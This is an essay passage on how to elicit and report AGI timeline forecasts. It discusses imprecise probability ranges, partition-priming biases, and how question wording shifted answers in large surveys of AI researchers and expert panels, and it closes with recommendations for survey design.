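In the discussion of the *AI 2027* timeline model, one critic urged forecasters not to publish distributions more precise than they can justify. A modeller choosing between medians of 40 and 50, with no reason to favour either, should include both and everything between them. The modeller can still exclude values that seem implausible. The critic, for example, was willing to rule out a median of 2060 for AGI because AI progress seemed too fast for it.

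The reply was that nobody could specify the inputs precisely, but that putting numbers on them was more transparent than reasoning without numbers. The critic answered that a range is also quantitative and describes imprecise beliefs more accurately. For example, a forecaster who can't choose between the 4-month and 8-month doubling times in Kokotajlo's uplift model would report a range of January 2028 to June 2029 instead of one date.

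This proposal avoids the problems of the widest sets, because the ranges exclude values that the forecaster has reason to reject. It doesn't avoid dilation or the difficulty with bets. The ends of a range are also hard to justify, since someone who can't choose between 40 and 50 probably can't say why the range should stop at 50 instead of 52. Still, it is more honest to give a rough range and explain its limits than to give a curve whose exact shape nobody would defend.

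### Judges who take their scale from the question

Forecasts that people make without a model also depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Decision analysts often list events and ask an expert for the probability of each. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that the answers are systematically biased towards equal probabilities. Its explanation is that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know.

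Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) produced this effect by changing only the wording of a question, in experiments that *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* set out to replicate. One version was how likely it is that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week. This suggests two possibilities, hotter or not, and dividing the probability equally gives Sunday 1/2. Another version was how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and gives Sunday 1/7. Both questions are about the same event, but people's answers leaned towards 1/2 or 1/7 depending on the wording. Keynes's example of the book of unknown colour has the same structure, except that these people knew something about the weather.

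Asking for a range of probabilities instead of a single number may not help. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on how the question divided the possibilities.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers tested two ways of asking for dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and report the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). A randomly assigned half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the median answers, which come from Adamczewski.

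| Time from the survey | Researchers asked for years | Researchers asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | not asked |
| 10 years | not asked | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | not asked | 50% |
| 50 years | 90% | not asked |

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves within each group. The average curve reached a 50% chance in 17 years for the group asked for years and in 34 years for the group asked for probabilities. The difference had also gone in this direction in 2016 and 2022. Because people were assigned a question at random, the wording must have caused nearly all of the difference. The survey doesn't show why the wording had this effect or which group was closer to the truth.

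By comparison, the choice of curve hardly matters. The gamma distributions that Grace and colleagues used can't always pass through all three of a person's answers. In one case the curve gave a probability of 99.98% where the researcher had said 90%. But when Adamczewski used curves that fit every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

Another difference in wording had an even larger effect. Some researchers answered a question about machines doing every *occupation* instead of every task, and the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events seem almost identical. This comparison is less clean, because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after others about particular jobs. Adamczewski pooled the two questions with equal weight and got a median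 of 2073. He also noted that if answers depend this much on wording, purists might say that experts have no settled opinion to measure, which is close to the argument for using imprecise probabilities.

Changing the scale for the probability can matter more than changing the wording of the event. In a public survey discussed in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people's estimates of the risk of human extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. One commenter suggested that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, whereas odds remind them of lotteries. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because they have firmer opinions or more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the ratio between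 their two estimates were a thousand times smaller, it would still be 1,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the newest large panel survey of AGI dates in April and May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert thought that assumption 80% likely, which implies an overall chance of only about 40% by 2050. The survey had no second group who gave probabilities for fixed years, so we can't tell how much the wording influenced these dates.

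### What to ask forecasters

Grace and colleagues gave each person only one kind of question, to avoid confusion. This worked well for measuring the effect of wording, but people had no chance to notice that the other wording would have changed their answers. A survey meant to find out what people believe should ask each person for both dates and probabilities, in random order, then show them any conflict and let them revise their answers. Publishing both the first and revised answers would show how much the wording mattered.

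The same method works for rates. If someone gives a median doubling time of 7 months, the survey should show them that this means 1.7 doublings a year and ask whether that is also their median growth rate. If they would have answered 3.5, their two answers conflict, which they would not have noticed from either question alone. For small probabilities, the survey should show each answer both as a percentage and as "1 in *N*".

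A survey that lists scenarios should give different people lists that divide the same possibilities differently. It should also present its results as answers to the question it asked. The institute's panel once had to predict what share of its own members would say that "rapid" progress best described 2030. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected this after criticism.

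Finally, a survey should ask what people think the date depends on, such as a new discovery or larger training runs. Their answers would give a modeller some evidence for choosing a scale or weighting several.
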